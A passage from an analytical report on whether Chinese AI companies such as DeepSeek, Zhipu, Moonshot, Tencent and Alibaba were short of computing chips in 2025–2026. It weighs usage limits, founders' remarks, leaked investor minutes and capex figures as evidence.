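The new plans raised the price of Kimi Code, Moonshot's programming tool. The cheapest plan still costs 49 yuan but no longer includes Kimi Code for new customers, who now have to pay at least 99 yuan to get it. During the pause, Moonshot had announced that it would separate Kimi Code from its other services to match its compute to demand more precisely, according to the notice reproduced in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026). Kimi Code also limits usage over a rolling five-hour period, as American firms do.

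Moonshot also rations access by speed. Its international plans offer paying customers a queue four times faster for agent tasks (Kimi, 2026), so free users wait longest when the service is busy.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 24 October and apologised two days later to subscribers who had run into usage limits. According to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026), it blamed its own software, which had been wasting allowances by starting too many sub-agents (helpers that each take on part of a task) and writing answers that were too long. Moonshot changed the settings and cut each subscriber's recorded usage by 25% of the monthly allowance, about a week's use, or to zero for those who had used less than that.

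A company at the limit of its capacity would be reluctant to give all its subscribers an extra week of use. The October limits therefore look more like the result of a software mistake than of a chip shortage, although the mistake would also have wasted computing power needed to serve users.

### What brought relief?

| Company and new model | Measure in 2026 | Stated cause | Duration | What ended it |
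|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, GLM-4.7 | New coding subscriptions cut to 20% of the daily level, 23 January | Rapid growth in users | Limits of some kind until 31 July | More domestic chips and dearer plans |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | Coding plan prices up 30–60%, 12 February | Rapid growth in users | Until new plans replaced the old ones on 30 July | Pro plan rose further, to 538 yuan |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | New consumer subscriptions paused, 19 July | Requests near the limit of its cluster | Three months at most | New plans; Moonshot had promised more capacity |
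| Moonshot, K3.1 Pro | Subscribers hit usage limits, October | Software used up allowances unnecessarily | About two days | New settings and a partial refund of usage |

Each of these cases followed a popular release, and neither company blamed a loss of chips or a new export rule. Washington had just relaxed its policy on the H200 when Zhipu introduced its cap in January. As with DeepSeek in 2025, the releases explain when the shortages happened, but export controls may explain why the companies had so little spare capacity.

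Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights (its parameters) by 27 July so that other companies could run the model on their own chips, as they had run R1. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that publishing weights turns other firms' computing power into an advantage for the developer. If some customers moved to other hosts, Moonshot could have reopened sales with fewer new chips than it would have needed to serve the original surge.

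Zhipu's restrictions lasted much longer than DeepSeek's 19-day refusal of top-ups in 2025. Six months is a long time to wait for ordinary deliveries and installation, especially for a company that was already expanding its clusters in February. The delay could mean that Zhipu had trouble getting chips, or that demand grew as fast as its supply.

Zhipu's prices also prolonged the shortage. On the plans it sold until the end of July, the full monthly allowance of tokens would have cost roughly 15 to 30 times the subscription fee through the API. A 149-yuan plan therefore offered at least 2,200 yuan of service a month. Few subscribers would use all of it, but the plans were most attractive to those who would. If Zhipu had charged 538 yuan in January, it might have been able to loosen its cap considerably, or drop it, with the same chips.

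## What have Chinese AI founders and researchers said about chips?

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made the best-known remark about chips in July 2024, six months before R1 made the company famous. When Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, asked whether he planned to raise money, Liang said he had no short-term plans to do so. He said money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*.

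Liang was well placed to compare DeepSeek's need for money with its need for chips, because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek and had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100s. He wasn't seeking investors at the time, so he had little reason to invent a shortage. But he didn't say how many more chips he wanted or what for. He most likely wanted them for training, since DeepSeek then concentrated on research and had no mass-market product to run.

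In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to less efficient model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to models learning less from the same data. On that estimate, matching the best foreign methods could help a Chinese laboratory as much as quadrupling its computing power.

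### How much is a remark worth?

Claims about a company's chips are much more reliable from people who have seen them. In Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, from early 2025, participants put DeepSeek's stock at around 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, and said it had bought no chips in breach of American rules. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. Although these people follow the industry closely, their estimates differed by a factor of about four.

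A specific claim is also better evidence than a general one. Nearly every AI company would like more compute, so outsiders learn very little when a founder says so. But when DeepSeek wrote in April 2026 that a lack of high-end chips limited its V4-Pro service, customers could see whether the service was slow and could check later whether Huawei's supernodes brought the price down.

A speaker on a conference panel can exaggerate without penalty, but directors of a company that lists in Hong Kong can face legal claims over a misleading prospectus. Executives who mislead shareholders on earnings calls may also have to answer to regulators.

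Founders have reasons both to exaggerate a chip shortage and to play it down. Exaggerating it helps them ask for capital or state support, excuse a weak model, and make a good one look more impressive. Playing it down reassures customers and investors, suits a Chinese government that wants companies to rely on domestic chips, and avoids telling Washington that its export controls work.

### The Beijing panel of January 2026

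On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a conference called AGI-Next in Beijing. A panel moderator there asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20% and called that very optimistic.

Lin's first reason was compute. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that "U.S. compute may overall exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. He said American laboratories put a huge amount of their compute into research on next-generation models, whereas at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Business Today (2026) quotes a blunter translation, in which Lin says his side is "stretched thin".

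Lin's comparison with America is the weaker part of his statement. The range he gave is very wide, "ours" could mean Alibaba's compute or China's, and he had no inside knowledge of OpenAI. But he did know how his own team used its chips, and his account of that bears directly on training. Suppose a Chinese team has 10,000 chips and uses 80% of them for delivery, leaving 2,000 for research. An American rival with 100,000 chips that puts half into research would have ten times as many chips overall but 25 times as many for research. If Lin was right, the gap in training compute may be wider than the gap in total compute.

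"Delivery" isn't quite the same as serving. Lin said in his talk that much of Qwen's work was tied to Alibaba Cloud's customers, and that Qwen also supplied them with specialised models, such as ones for searching text or filtering harmful content. Making those models takes some training compute. Alibaba had also chosen to put paying customers ahead of research, which a company with a fixed budget might do even if it had easy access to chips. Lin's remark is therefore good evidence that research at Qwen was short of compute, but weaker evidence that Alibaba couldn't buy more. Business Today connected the remark to export controls, which Lin doesn't mention in ChinaTalk's abridged transcript.

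Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more optimistic and thought China's chances were quite high. He said the main bottlenecks included chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the software that chips depend on. But he prefaced this with "If compute ultimately becomes the bottleneck", which suggests he thought it hadn't yet, and he considered the shortage of people willing to take big research risks more important. He said Chinese teams can improve on a method with very few GPUs once someone else has proved that it works.

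Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap with American models "might still be widening". He argued that the success of China's open models gives too flattering a picture, because American companies keep most of their models closed. On compute, he talked mostly about diminishing returns, saying that a company might spend one or two billion on a larger training run and gain very little. He did not complain of a shortage, but eleven days later Zhipu announced that it would cut daily sales of its coding plan by 80%.

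Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that Muon, a training method his team had adopted, doubled what a model learned from each token. For a company that trains large models, that is worth about as much as doubling its training chips. This is weak evidence that chips were scarce, because a company with plenty of them would want the same improvement.

### What Liang told investors in 2026

By 2026 Liang did want outside money. DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in late May or June, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. In July, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors began circulating online. They contain the most detailed account of a Chinese lab's chips attributed to its founder. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang reported on them for Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's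 Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

DeepSeek's behaviour suggests that the minutes are at least partly genuine. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the company suspended a second funding round within days of the leak, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. If someone had made up the whole document, DeepSeek could have denied it, which would have been much less disruptive than suspending the round. Some of its figures could still be wrong, and Bloomberg had not verified the text.

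In the minutes, Liang says that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" and attributes the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. He puts DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. He says DeepSeek trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

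A fleet of 20,000 chips would be nearly ten times as many as the 2,048 that trained V3. If all of them were as fast as H100s and worked on nothing else, they could repeat V3's final training run in about six days. But the H series also includes the much slower H20, and a fleet equivalent to 20,000 H20s would need more than five weeks. The minutes also don't show how many of the chips were serving users.

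If most of the hardware arrived in spring 2026, DeepSeek gained a lot of capacity around the time it released V4. That could help explain why it made the 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent in May, a month after blaming the high price on a lack of chips.

### Money as well as chips

In 2024 Liang said money wasn't the problem, but in the 2026 minutes he blames both American restrictions and China's lower investment in AI. He says the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions for China's best, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

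That sounds too pessimistic if he meant only the final training run. A model with 800 billion active parameters takes about 22 times as much arithmetic per token as V3. If it were trained on 100 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as V3, the run would take roughly 400 million chip-hours at V3's efficiency. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $800 million, or a ninth of what DeepSeek raised.

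If DeepSeek bought the chips, it would need about 140,000 of them to finish in four months. At $30,000 each, they would cost $4.2 billion, not including buildings, networks or electricity. DeepSeek would also need compute for experiments, failed runs and serving the finished model. Liang's claim is plausible if it includes all of this. But it relies on a guess about the size of American models, because the leading American companies don't publish their parameter counts. Liang was also speaking to people he wanted money from, which gave him a reason to describe the goal as very expensive.

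A different passage is harder to explain as a sales pitch. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. He said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China. DeepSeek spent money on Huawei mainly to support a Chinese alternative.

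Founders rarely gain from admitting such a thing, so the remark is more believable than most if the minutes are genuine. It also complicates the case for scarcity, because a company with access to forbidden chips isn't completely cut off, though it probably pays more for them, can't rely on the supply and takes a legal risk. The participants in the closed-door discussion in 2025 were confident that DeepSeek bought no such chips, but they may have been right only at the time or may not have known.

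### When Liang played chips down

At the same meeting, Liang also described work that isn't limited by chips. According to Momentum Works, a consultancy that translated some of the questions and answers, he said that exploratory research "doesn't burn cards", meaning that it uses few GPUs, because it depends on ideas. An investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from its main body of text. Liang said that it would, but that the bottleneck was high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor GPUs determined how fast DeepSeek could produce it.

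He had said a few minutes earlier that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much high-quality labelling as American companies, so his answers on money don't entirely fit together. His answers on chips are easier to reconcile, because DeepSeek could have enough chips for the early stages of its work but far too few for the last. A researcher can test an idea on a small model with a few chips, and people have to label data however many chips the company owns, but training a much larger model on the results takes a great many.

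Liang also complained that China has far too many companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products rely on, while America has perhaps three. He said this spreads resources thin. If China's chips are split among a dozen developers, each can be short of training compute even when the country has enough in total for a few very large runs. Mergers might fix this, but looser export controls alone would not.

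According to ChinaTalk, investors asked most often about training on Chinese chips. In the minutes, Liang calls Huawei's 950 supernode comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. He says production capacity is the supernode's main constraint and expects most of the software problems to be solved within a year. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people for the forecast that Huawei would start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

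The forecast implies that Huawei's earlier deliveries were mainly for serving models to users. It also fits Huawei's published schedule, which lists the Ascend 950DT, a version designed partly for training, for the end of 2026. So even if Huawei delivered all 16,000 of the chips it had allocated, they may have added little to DeepSeek's training compute, except by freeing Nvidia chips that had been serving users.

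### DeepSeek's admission in writing

The clearest statement about training comes from DeepSeek's technical report on a model it released in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) acknowledges that the model has less world knowledge than Google's Gemini 3 Pro "due to fewer total training FLOPs". FLOPs are the individual calculations a computer performs, and their total measures the compute used in training. DeepSeek planned to close the gap by using more compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of text.

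The explanation makes technical sense. A model learns facts from its training text and stores them in its parameters, so broader knowledge generally takes more text or more parameters, both of which require more computation. Reasoning can improve substantially with extra training on top of an existing model. The same report attributes reasoning scores comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-5 to a larger compute budget. DeepSeek evidently had enough compute to improve V3.2's reasoning, but had not used enough in pre-training to match Gemini's knowledge.

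This is stronger evidence than a remark on a panel, because DeepSeek knew exactly how much compute it had used and named a specific weakness that other researchers could test. It could only estimate Google's total, but the difference is probably so large that a rough estimate was enough.

DeepSeek doesn't explain in the report why it used so little training compute. This was partly because V3.2 was an update of V3 with the same basic design, and DeepSeek had not pre-trained a larger successor in the year since V3. It may have lacked the chips, or it may have preferred to wait for a better design before paying for a big run. Liang's 2024 complaint about chip bans makes a lack of chips more likely. Even so, DeepSeek admits only to low training compute in the report, which is indirect evidence of scarcity.

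### What stock market listings add

Zhipu and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that also builds large models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that the listings gave outsiders a rare view of the economics of such companies. These accounts are useful evidence here because auditors check them.

Zhipu's accounts give an upper limit on what it could have spent on training. Its research and development budget for the first half of 2025 was about $220 million. If Zhipu had spent all of that on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could have kept about 25,000 running for the whole six months. It also had to pay researchers and buy data, so the real number must have been lower, unless it found cheaper chips. The budget was more than eight times Zhipu's revenue, so research was then a far bigger part of the company than selling access to its models.

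Zhipu's spending can't show how many chips it would have bought in a free market, and a prospectus is little help either. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so an AI company on the US Entity List would warn investors about chip supply whether or not it had enough chips.

### Zhipu considers its own chip

In July 2026, while Zhipu was still limiting sales of its coding plan, The Information reported that the company was considering designing its own AI chip. Three people with direct knowledge of the chip plan said that surging demand and American export controls were making compute a growing constraint. Zhipu had made preliminary inquiries with Chinese chip design companies but hadn't chosen one.

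Developing a chip is expensive and distracts a young company from its models. If Zhipu went ahead with its plan, that would therefore be good evidence that it expected a long shortage, and stronger evidence than founders' complaints, which require no such commitment. Preliminary inquiries would be weaker evidence because they cost very little. Zhipu could also want its own chip for reasons other than a shortage. Google and Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can pay for, but they also design their own AI chips because a chip built for one company's needs can be cheaper to run.

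The proposed chip would be "optimized for running its models", which suggests it is meant for serving users, where Zhipu was visibly short of computing power. It wouldn't help soon. Lin recalled at the Beijing conference that Alibaba's chip designers once asked him what models would look like in three years, because they needed that long to bring out a chip. On that schedule, a chip that Zhipu began in mid-2026 would arrive in 2029. A new design also wouldn't add factories, so if Yao is right that China's main difficulty is producing enough chips, Zhipu would have to compete with Huawei and others for the same production lines.

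## What do Tencent and Alibaba tell investors about chips and spending?

Tencent and Alibaba are listed companies, so they publish accounts every quarter and then answer analysts' questions on a conference call. The accounts include capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres. Outsiders often use capex as a rough measure of how much compute a company is adding, and listen to the call for an explanation when capex jumps or falls.

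### What capex includes and leaves out

According to Tencent's filing for the third quarter of 2026, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公佈* (腾讯控股, 2026), capex mainly covers IT infrastructure (computers, parts and software), data centres, land-use rights, office campuses and intellectual property other than media content. AI chips fall under IT infrastructure, along with the ordinary processors and storage that run WeChat and Tencent's games. The headline capex figure is a single total for all these categories.

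Tencent records a server as capex when it takes delivery but may pay for it earlier or later, so each quarter has one figure for capex and another for cash paid.

| Tencent's capex, billion yuan | Recorded | Paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 | 37.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 65.1 |

iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* attributes the 2025 gap to suppliers' usual 60-day payment terms. A server that arrived on 15 June counted as second-quarter capex, but Tencent paid for it in mid-August. Recorded capex had been 19.1 billion yuan in the second quarter, so in the third Tencent was still paying for an earlier, larger batch.

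Three figures circulated for Tencent's capital expenditure (capex) in the first quarter of 2026. Its finance chief gave 31.2 billion yuan of operating capex and 0.7 billion of other capex, which add up to the 31.9 billion in the accounts. Zhang also reports in *Tencent's First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion* that the company paid 37 billion yuan for capex. Mixing these figures can badly distort the trend. From the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, recorded capex rose 146% and payments rose 85%, but comparing the later payments with the earlier recorded capex would give an increase of 185%.

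By late 2026, advance payments were the largest item missing from capex. *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* (韦, 2026) reports that Tencent made large prepayments for compute in the third quarter and counted them under operating cash flow instead of capex. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was minus 69.1 billion yuan. Without the prepayments it would have been 16.9 billion, so the prepayments came to about 86 billion, more than the quarter's capex. At the end of June, Tencent had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt. By the end of September, it had 13.7 billion more debt than cash.

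Companies normally treat advance payments for equipment they will own as investment. Tencent's accounting therefore suggests that it was prepaying for compute it would rent, although it described the payments only as compute purchases. Tencent said the payments would support its office assistant WorkBuddy, AI features in other products, cloud customers and upgrades to its Hy (Hunyuan) models. These uses include both training and serving.

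A company's capex can exclude the compute it rents. If Tencent rents chips in Malaysia by the hour, the rent is an operating cost, and the chips count towards the data centre owner's capex. A Chinese company could double its training compute this way without changing its own capex. Yicai's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported in November 2025 that Tencent had advanced A100 and H100 chips in its overseas cloud and gaming operations, while chip supply limited its growth on the mainland.

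### Tencent in 2025: plenty of money, too few chips

In May 2025, a month after Washington stopped sales of the H20, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had a strong stockpile of high-end chips that would last for several more generations of models. In August he again said that Tencent had enough chips for training.

Whether a stockpile of chips is enough depends on what a company plans to train. Lau also said in May that Tencent was moving away from the American belief in ever larger training clusters and could get very good results from smaller ones. A stockpile that lasts for several generations of modest models might not be enough for one very large model. His remarks show that Tencent had enough chips to carry out its plans that year, but not how many it had or whether it would have planned something bigger with more.

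Tencent's capex then fell to 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier (Tencent, 2025), although revenue grew by 15%. When an analyst asked whether the company was being too cautious about AI, Lau replied that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use but not for its cloud customers, as Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*. He said that when chips are short, "we prioritize internal use instead of renting it out externally", and that cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage.

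Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* adds that Tencent's full-year capex would be above the 2024 level but below the company's earlier guidance, because of the supply of AI chips and not a change of strategy. Gülen (2025), in *Tencent slows spending due to lack of GPUs*, wrote that capex would keep falling, but it rose to about 19.6 billion yuan in the next quarter.

Tencent's accounts support Lau's explanation. In the same quarter, the company generated 58.5 billion yuan of free cash flow and held 102.4 billion yuan more cash than debt. It also said customers were waiting to rent chips, yet it was spending less. Restricted supply would produce that combination, but weak demand or a shortage of cash would not. This is better evidence of compute scarcity than any of the notices that DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot posted, because outsiders can see that Tencent could have paid for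 more chips. However, it only concerns chips for cloud customers in China. Lau said Tencent had enough chips for training.

In March 2026, Lau told reporters that Tencent's capital spending was about 79 billion yuan in 2025, up from 77 billion in 2024. Mo and Kim (2026) report in *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* that this was less than Tencent had expected internally, because it had trouble getting advanced AI chips.

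The shortfall can be estimated from Tencent's guidance a year earlier, which told investors to expect capex in the low teens as a percentage of revenue. Revenue for 2025 was about 752 billion yuan, so 12% would have been 90 billion, or 11 billion more than Tencent spent. The difference is about $1.6 billion, enough for at most 54,000 chips at the $30,000 assumed earlier for an H200, and fewer once servers and networks are included. According to the leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with investors, DeepSeek's whole fleet is equivalent to about 20,000 chips.

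### How Tencent explained the shortage in May 2026

Tencent gave its fullest explanation of the GPU shortage on 13 May 2026. In its *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an executive says that the shortage was much worse in China than in other countries for two reasons. One was "policy restrictions on certain foreign design GPUs being brought into China". The other was that the factories making Chinese-designed chips had limited capacity. The quoted phrase could cover both American export controls and Beijing's own limits on imports.

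The executive contrasted GPUs with CPUs (general-purpose processors) and networking chips. Tencent had secured a good supply of both from Intel, AMD and other companies it had dealt with for many years. The comparison is useful because the buyer and its finances were the same, and the main difference was that governments restricted GPUs but not the other chips. AI chips were also in heavy demand worldwide, so the restrictions may not explain the whole difference.

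James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company had "already made the choice and paid the price" by allocating chips to a range of internal services ahead of Tencent Cloud, including the Hunyuan model, AI agents in WeChat, the Yuanbao chatbot, advertising, games and WorkBuddy. In his view, most large technology companies with cloud businesses have one main internal use for their GPUs, whereas Tencent had several and could supply them all only because it rented out few chips.

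When Tencent turned away cloud customers in 2025, it was therefore protecting other uses of its chips, including training. Lin Junyang described almost the opposite at Alibaba, where work for customers took up most of the compute and left little for research. An equal shortage of chips can thus limit cloud sales at one company and research at another.

On the same call, Mitchell predicted that capex would rise substantially, especially in the second half of the year, as more Chinese-designed chips became available each month. Capex rose to 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter and 81.4 billion in the third. This makes the 2025 explanation more credible, since spending recovered when Tencent had said chips would arrive. Tencent said in its filing that it also gave more compute to GPU rental and paid access to models, and cloud revenue grew 35%.

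Tencent can't have spent much of the extra money on H200s. Its third-quarter capex was about $12.2 billion, while Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to all its Chinese customers in roughly the same three months. Tencent must have spent most of the money on domestic chips, other equipment, buildings or its data centres abroad.

Tencent's accounts also suggest how quickly its spending became working machines. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, starting when the equipment is ready for use. In the third quarter, Tencent reported 12.0 billion yuan of depreciation on property and equipment, 64% more than a year earlier and 2.4 billion more than in the previous quarter. If servers last five years, or 20 quarters, an extra 2.4 billion a quarter implies about 49 billion yuan of additional equipment in use. That is close to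 the second quarter's capex, so equipment seems to have come into use about a quarter after the spending. The estimate is rough because the depreciation figure includes buildings and the calculation ignores old machines going out of use. Still, much of the third quarter's record spending may not have added any working compute by the end of September.

### Lau on training and serving in November 2026

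Tencent held its third-quarter call on 18 November 2026, two days after Washington announced the new rule on overseas compute and a day before the rule's official date. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports that Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the next version of Hunyuan would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. According to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026), he reasoned that Chinese companies would have less advanced compute to use, whether they rented it abroad or built it there themselves.

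He was much less worried about serving, because he said Tencent's models are efficient enough for the domestic supply chain to fully support them. Mitchell saw no effect on the cloud business, which he said was "primarily running inference" and needed only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. He gave the example of Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper version of Tencent's newest model. According to Yicai's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), Mitchell said domestic chips were producing far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier.

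Tencent says that WorkBuddy already has more than 10 million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens a day. By comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week. If WorkBuddy ran on a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 and never reused stored computation, one day of serving would take more than twice as many calculations as V3's final training run. Mitchell's remark about needing few chips is plausible only if most of WorkBuddy's tokens go through much smaller models or come from stored computation.

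Tencent's position reversed in a year. In 2025 it had enough chips for training but had to turn away cloud customers. By November 2026 it was renting out more GPUs but expected training to slow. Domestic chips had eased the shortage that customers could see, while the American rule threatened the overseas compute that Tencent evidently wanted for training. Someone tracking only paused sales and usage limits would have concluded that Tencent's compute problems were easing.

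Lau was making a forecast, however. The rule had not yet taken effect when he spoke, and he didn't say how long the delay would be. Tencent had also just released Hy4, which it said ranked first among Chinese models on the Agent Arena leaderboard, so a lack of chips had not stopped it from producing a competitive model. His statement is good evidence that Tencent expected to have less compute for training in 2027, but it doesn't show that the company was short of compute in 2026.

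### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan

In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend more than 380 billion yuan over three years on AI and cloud infrastructure, more than in the previous ten years combined. 定焦One, a Chinese business publication, calculated that Alibaba's capital spending had passed 244 billion yuan after six quarters, or 64% of the budget in half the time. Alibaba has since said it will spend far more than the original figure.

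Even so, Alibaba was short of capacity. In May 2026 it told investors that none of its AI cards was idle and that the cost of servers had doubled. Its capital spending was 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter and 50.5 billion in the third, up 60% from a year earlier. On 19 November the chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that demand for compute still exceeded supply, according to 凤凰网财经, the Phoenix website's financial news desk.

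The remark that every card is in full use makes it unlikely that Alibaba had a large reserve of usable chips it was withholding from customers. It doesn't prove that Alibaba couldn't buy more. Chips are so expensive that any competent operator tries to keep them busy, and a company that trains its own models can always give spare ones to researchers.

Alibaba also gave three reasons for its increased spending, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026): more computing capacity, higher prices for chip components, and more CPUs to support AI agents, which run ordinary software as well as models. Higher component prices raise spending without adding computing power. CPUs are useful, but they are not AI chips and are unsuited to training large models.

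### How 60% more money can buy fewer servers

Suppose a company buys 100 servers at 1 million yuan each, spending 100 million. A year later the price has doubled to 2 million, and the company spends 160 million on 80 servers. Its spending has risen by 60%, but the number of servers it buys has fallen by 20%. Its total number of servers is still growing, but more slowly.

The example leaves out improvements in the chips. According to 定焦One, Alibaba's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, will be three times as fast as the current M890. If each of the 80 new servers did three times the work of an old one, they would match 240 old servers, and the company would be adding compute faster than before. Part of a price rise may therefore reflect better hardware.

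Alibaba's capex rose by 60%, and the company said that server costs had doubled. These figures don't show that it bought 20% fewer servers, because they may not cover the same period and capex includes much besides servers.

Higher prices alone can't explain the increase in Tencent's capex. Third-quarter capex was 6.3 times the figure of a year earlier, when spending was unusually low. It was 4.2 times the 2024 quarterly average of about 19 billion yuan, which is a fairer comparison. Even if servers cost twice as much, Tencent was buying about twice as many. Lau said equipment prices would stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. If he is right, the same budget should buy much more compute two years from now.

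### Low spending and high spending can both mean a shortage

Tencent in late 2025 and Alibaba in 2026 both had more demand than they could serve. Tencent spent little because it couldn't get the chips it wanted. Alibaba spent a lot, but its customers' demand grew faster than its capacity. An investor who saw only the spending figures would probably have thought that Tencent lacked ambition and that Alibaba had plenty of compute.

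The two cases differ as evidence of scarcity. Tencent had idle cash and willing customers, so something other than money was holding it back. Alibaba was evidently able to buy a lot of equipment, and its shortage might have come from the time needed to install it, or from cloud prices that were too low. Money was also a more serious limit for Alibaba in 2026 than it had been for Tencent a year earlier. Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, and in August it had sold new shares worth HK$80 billion to pay for AI.

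Changes from one quarter to the next are especially hard to interpret. Alibaba's capex fell by 26% between the second and third quarters of 2026. 定焦One attributed this to the timing of chip deliveries, which seems reasonable, but a fall in chip supply would look the same in the accounts. 定焦One also notes that Alibaba spent less than Tencent's 65.1 billion yuan. That is Tencent's cash figure, and the gap would have been about twice as large using Tencent's recorded capex.

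### Alibaba lowers its expectations

On the November call, Wu said the new American rule would affect next year's products and services. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the financial year that starts in April 2027, and by more than 50% again in 2028. 定焦One reports that the previous guidance was 50%. Yicai's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) describes the target as unchanged, but the cloud division had just grown by 53%, and most accounts of the call treat the new range as a cut.

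At the third quarter's rate, the division's revenue is about 244 billion yuan a year. Growth of 30% to 45% instead of 50% would mean 12 to 49 billion yuan less revenue in the following year. Alibaba was predicting that it would lose sales while customers still wanted more than it could supply, as we would expect if computing power were scarce.

Wu also said that Alibaba might lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032, and that capex might fall somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 20 gigawatts of power could run about 14 million of them, although Alibaba's data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing. If Alibaba spends less as a result, its capex will fall for much the same reason as Tencent's did in 2025.

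财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects most of its new AI compute after 2027 to come from the domestic chipmaker T-Head, and will invest heavily in expanding production. T-Head's new chips will reach large-scale production during 2027 and 2028, which leaves a gap of a year or more in which overseas compute may shrink before domestic supply can replace it.

### Training Qwen on Alibaba's own chips

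Wu also said Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. 定焦One calls this a landmark, because Chinese developers have usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones to run them. If domestic chips can train a leading model, Chinese training compute will depend less on export controls and more on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

Accounts of the call differ on whether Alibaba's chips could already train its largest models. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that T-Head's chips "are already capable of fully supporting the training" of even ultra-large models. Yicai reports that he expected them to reach that point by the first quarter of 2027, when the V900 is due. The difference may come from translation. In Ganglani's account, Alibaba could already train its largest models on its own chips if it had enough of them, while in Yicai's it still needed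 better hardware or software.

"Training" could also mean several things. Alibaba might be using T-Head chips for all of pre-training, for part of it alongside Nvidia chips, or only for later refinement of a model, which usually takes less compute. Wu's statement shows that Alibaba uses T-Head chips for some training, but not that it can manage without Nvidia.

Alibaba's plans for dividing its chips suggest that it expects good training chips to be harder to get than serving chips. T-Head's best chips will go first to Alibaba's own model developers and a few close partners. For serving, Alibaba will buy more types of chips, including those of other Chinese makers. Wu said that once production increased, Alibaba would be better able to "control and pace the speed at which we iterate our foundation models", which implies that chip supply was limiting the pace of model development in late 2026.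 He said it was too early to know how the new American rule would affect Qwen.

### What managers gain by blaming supply

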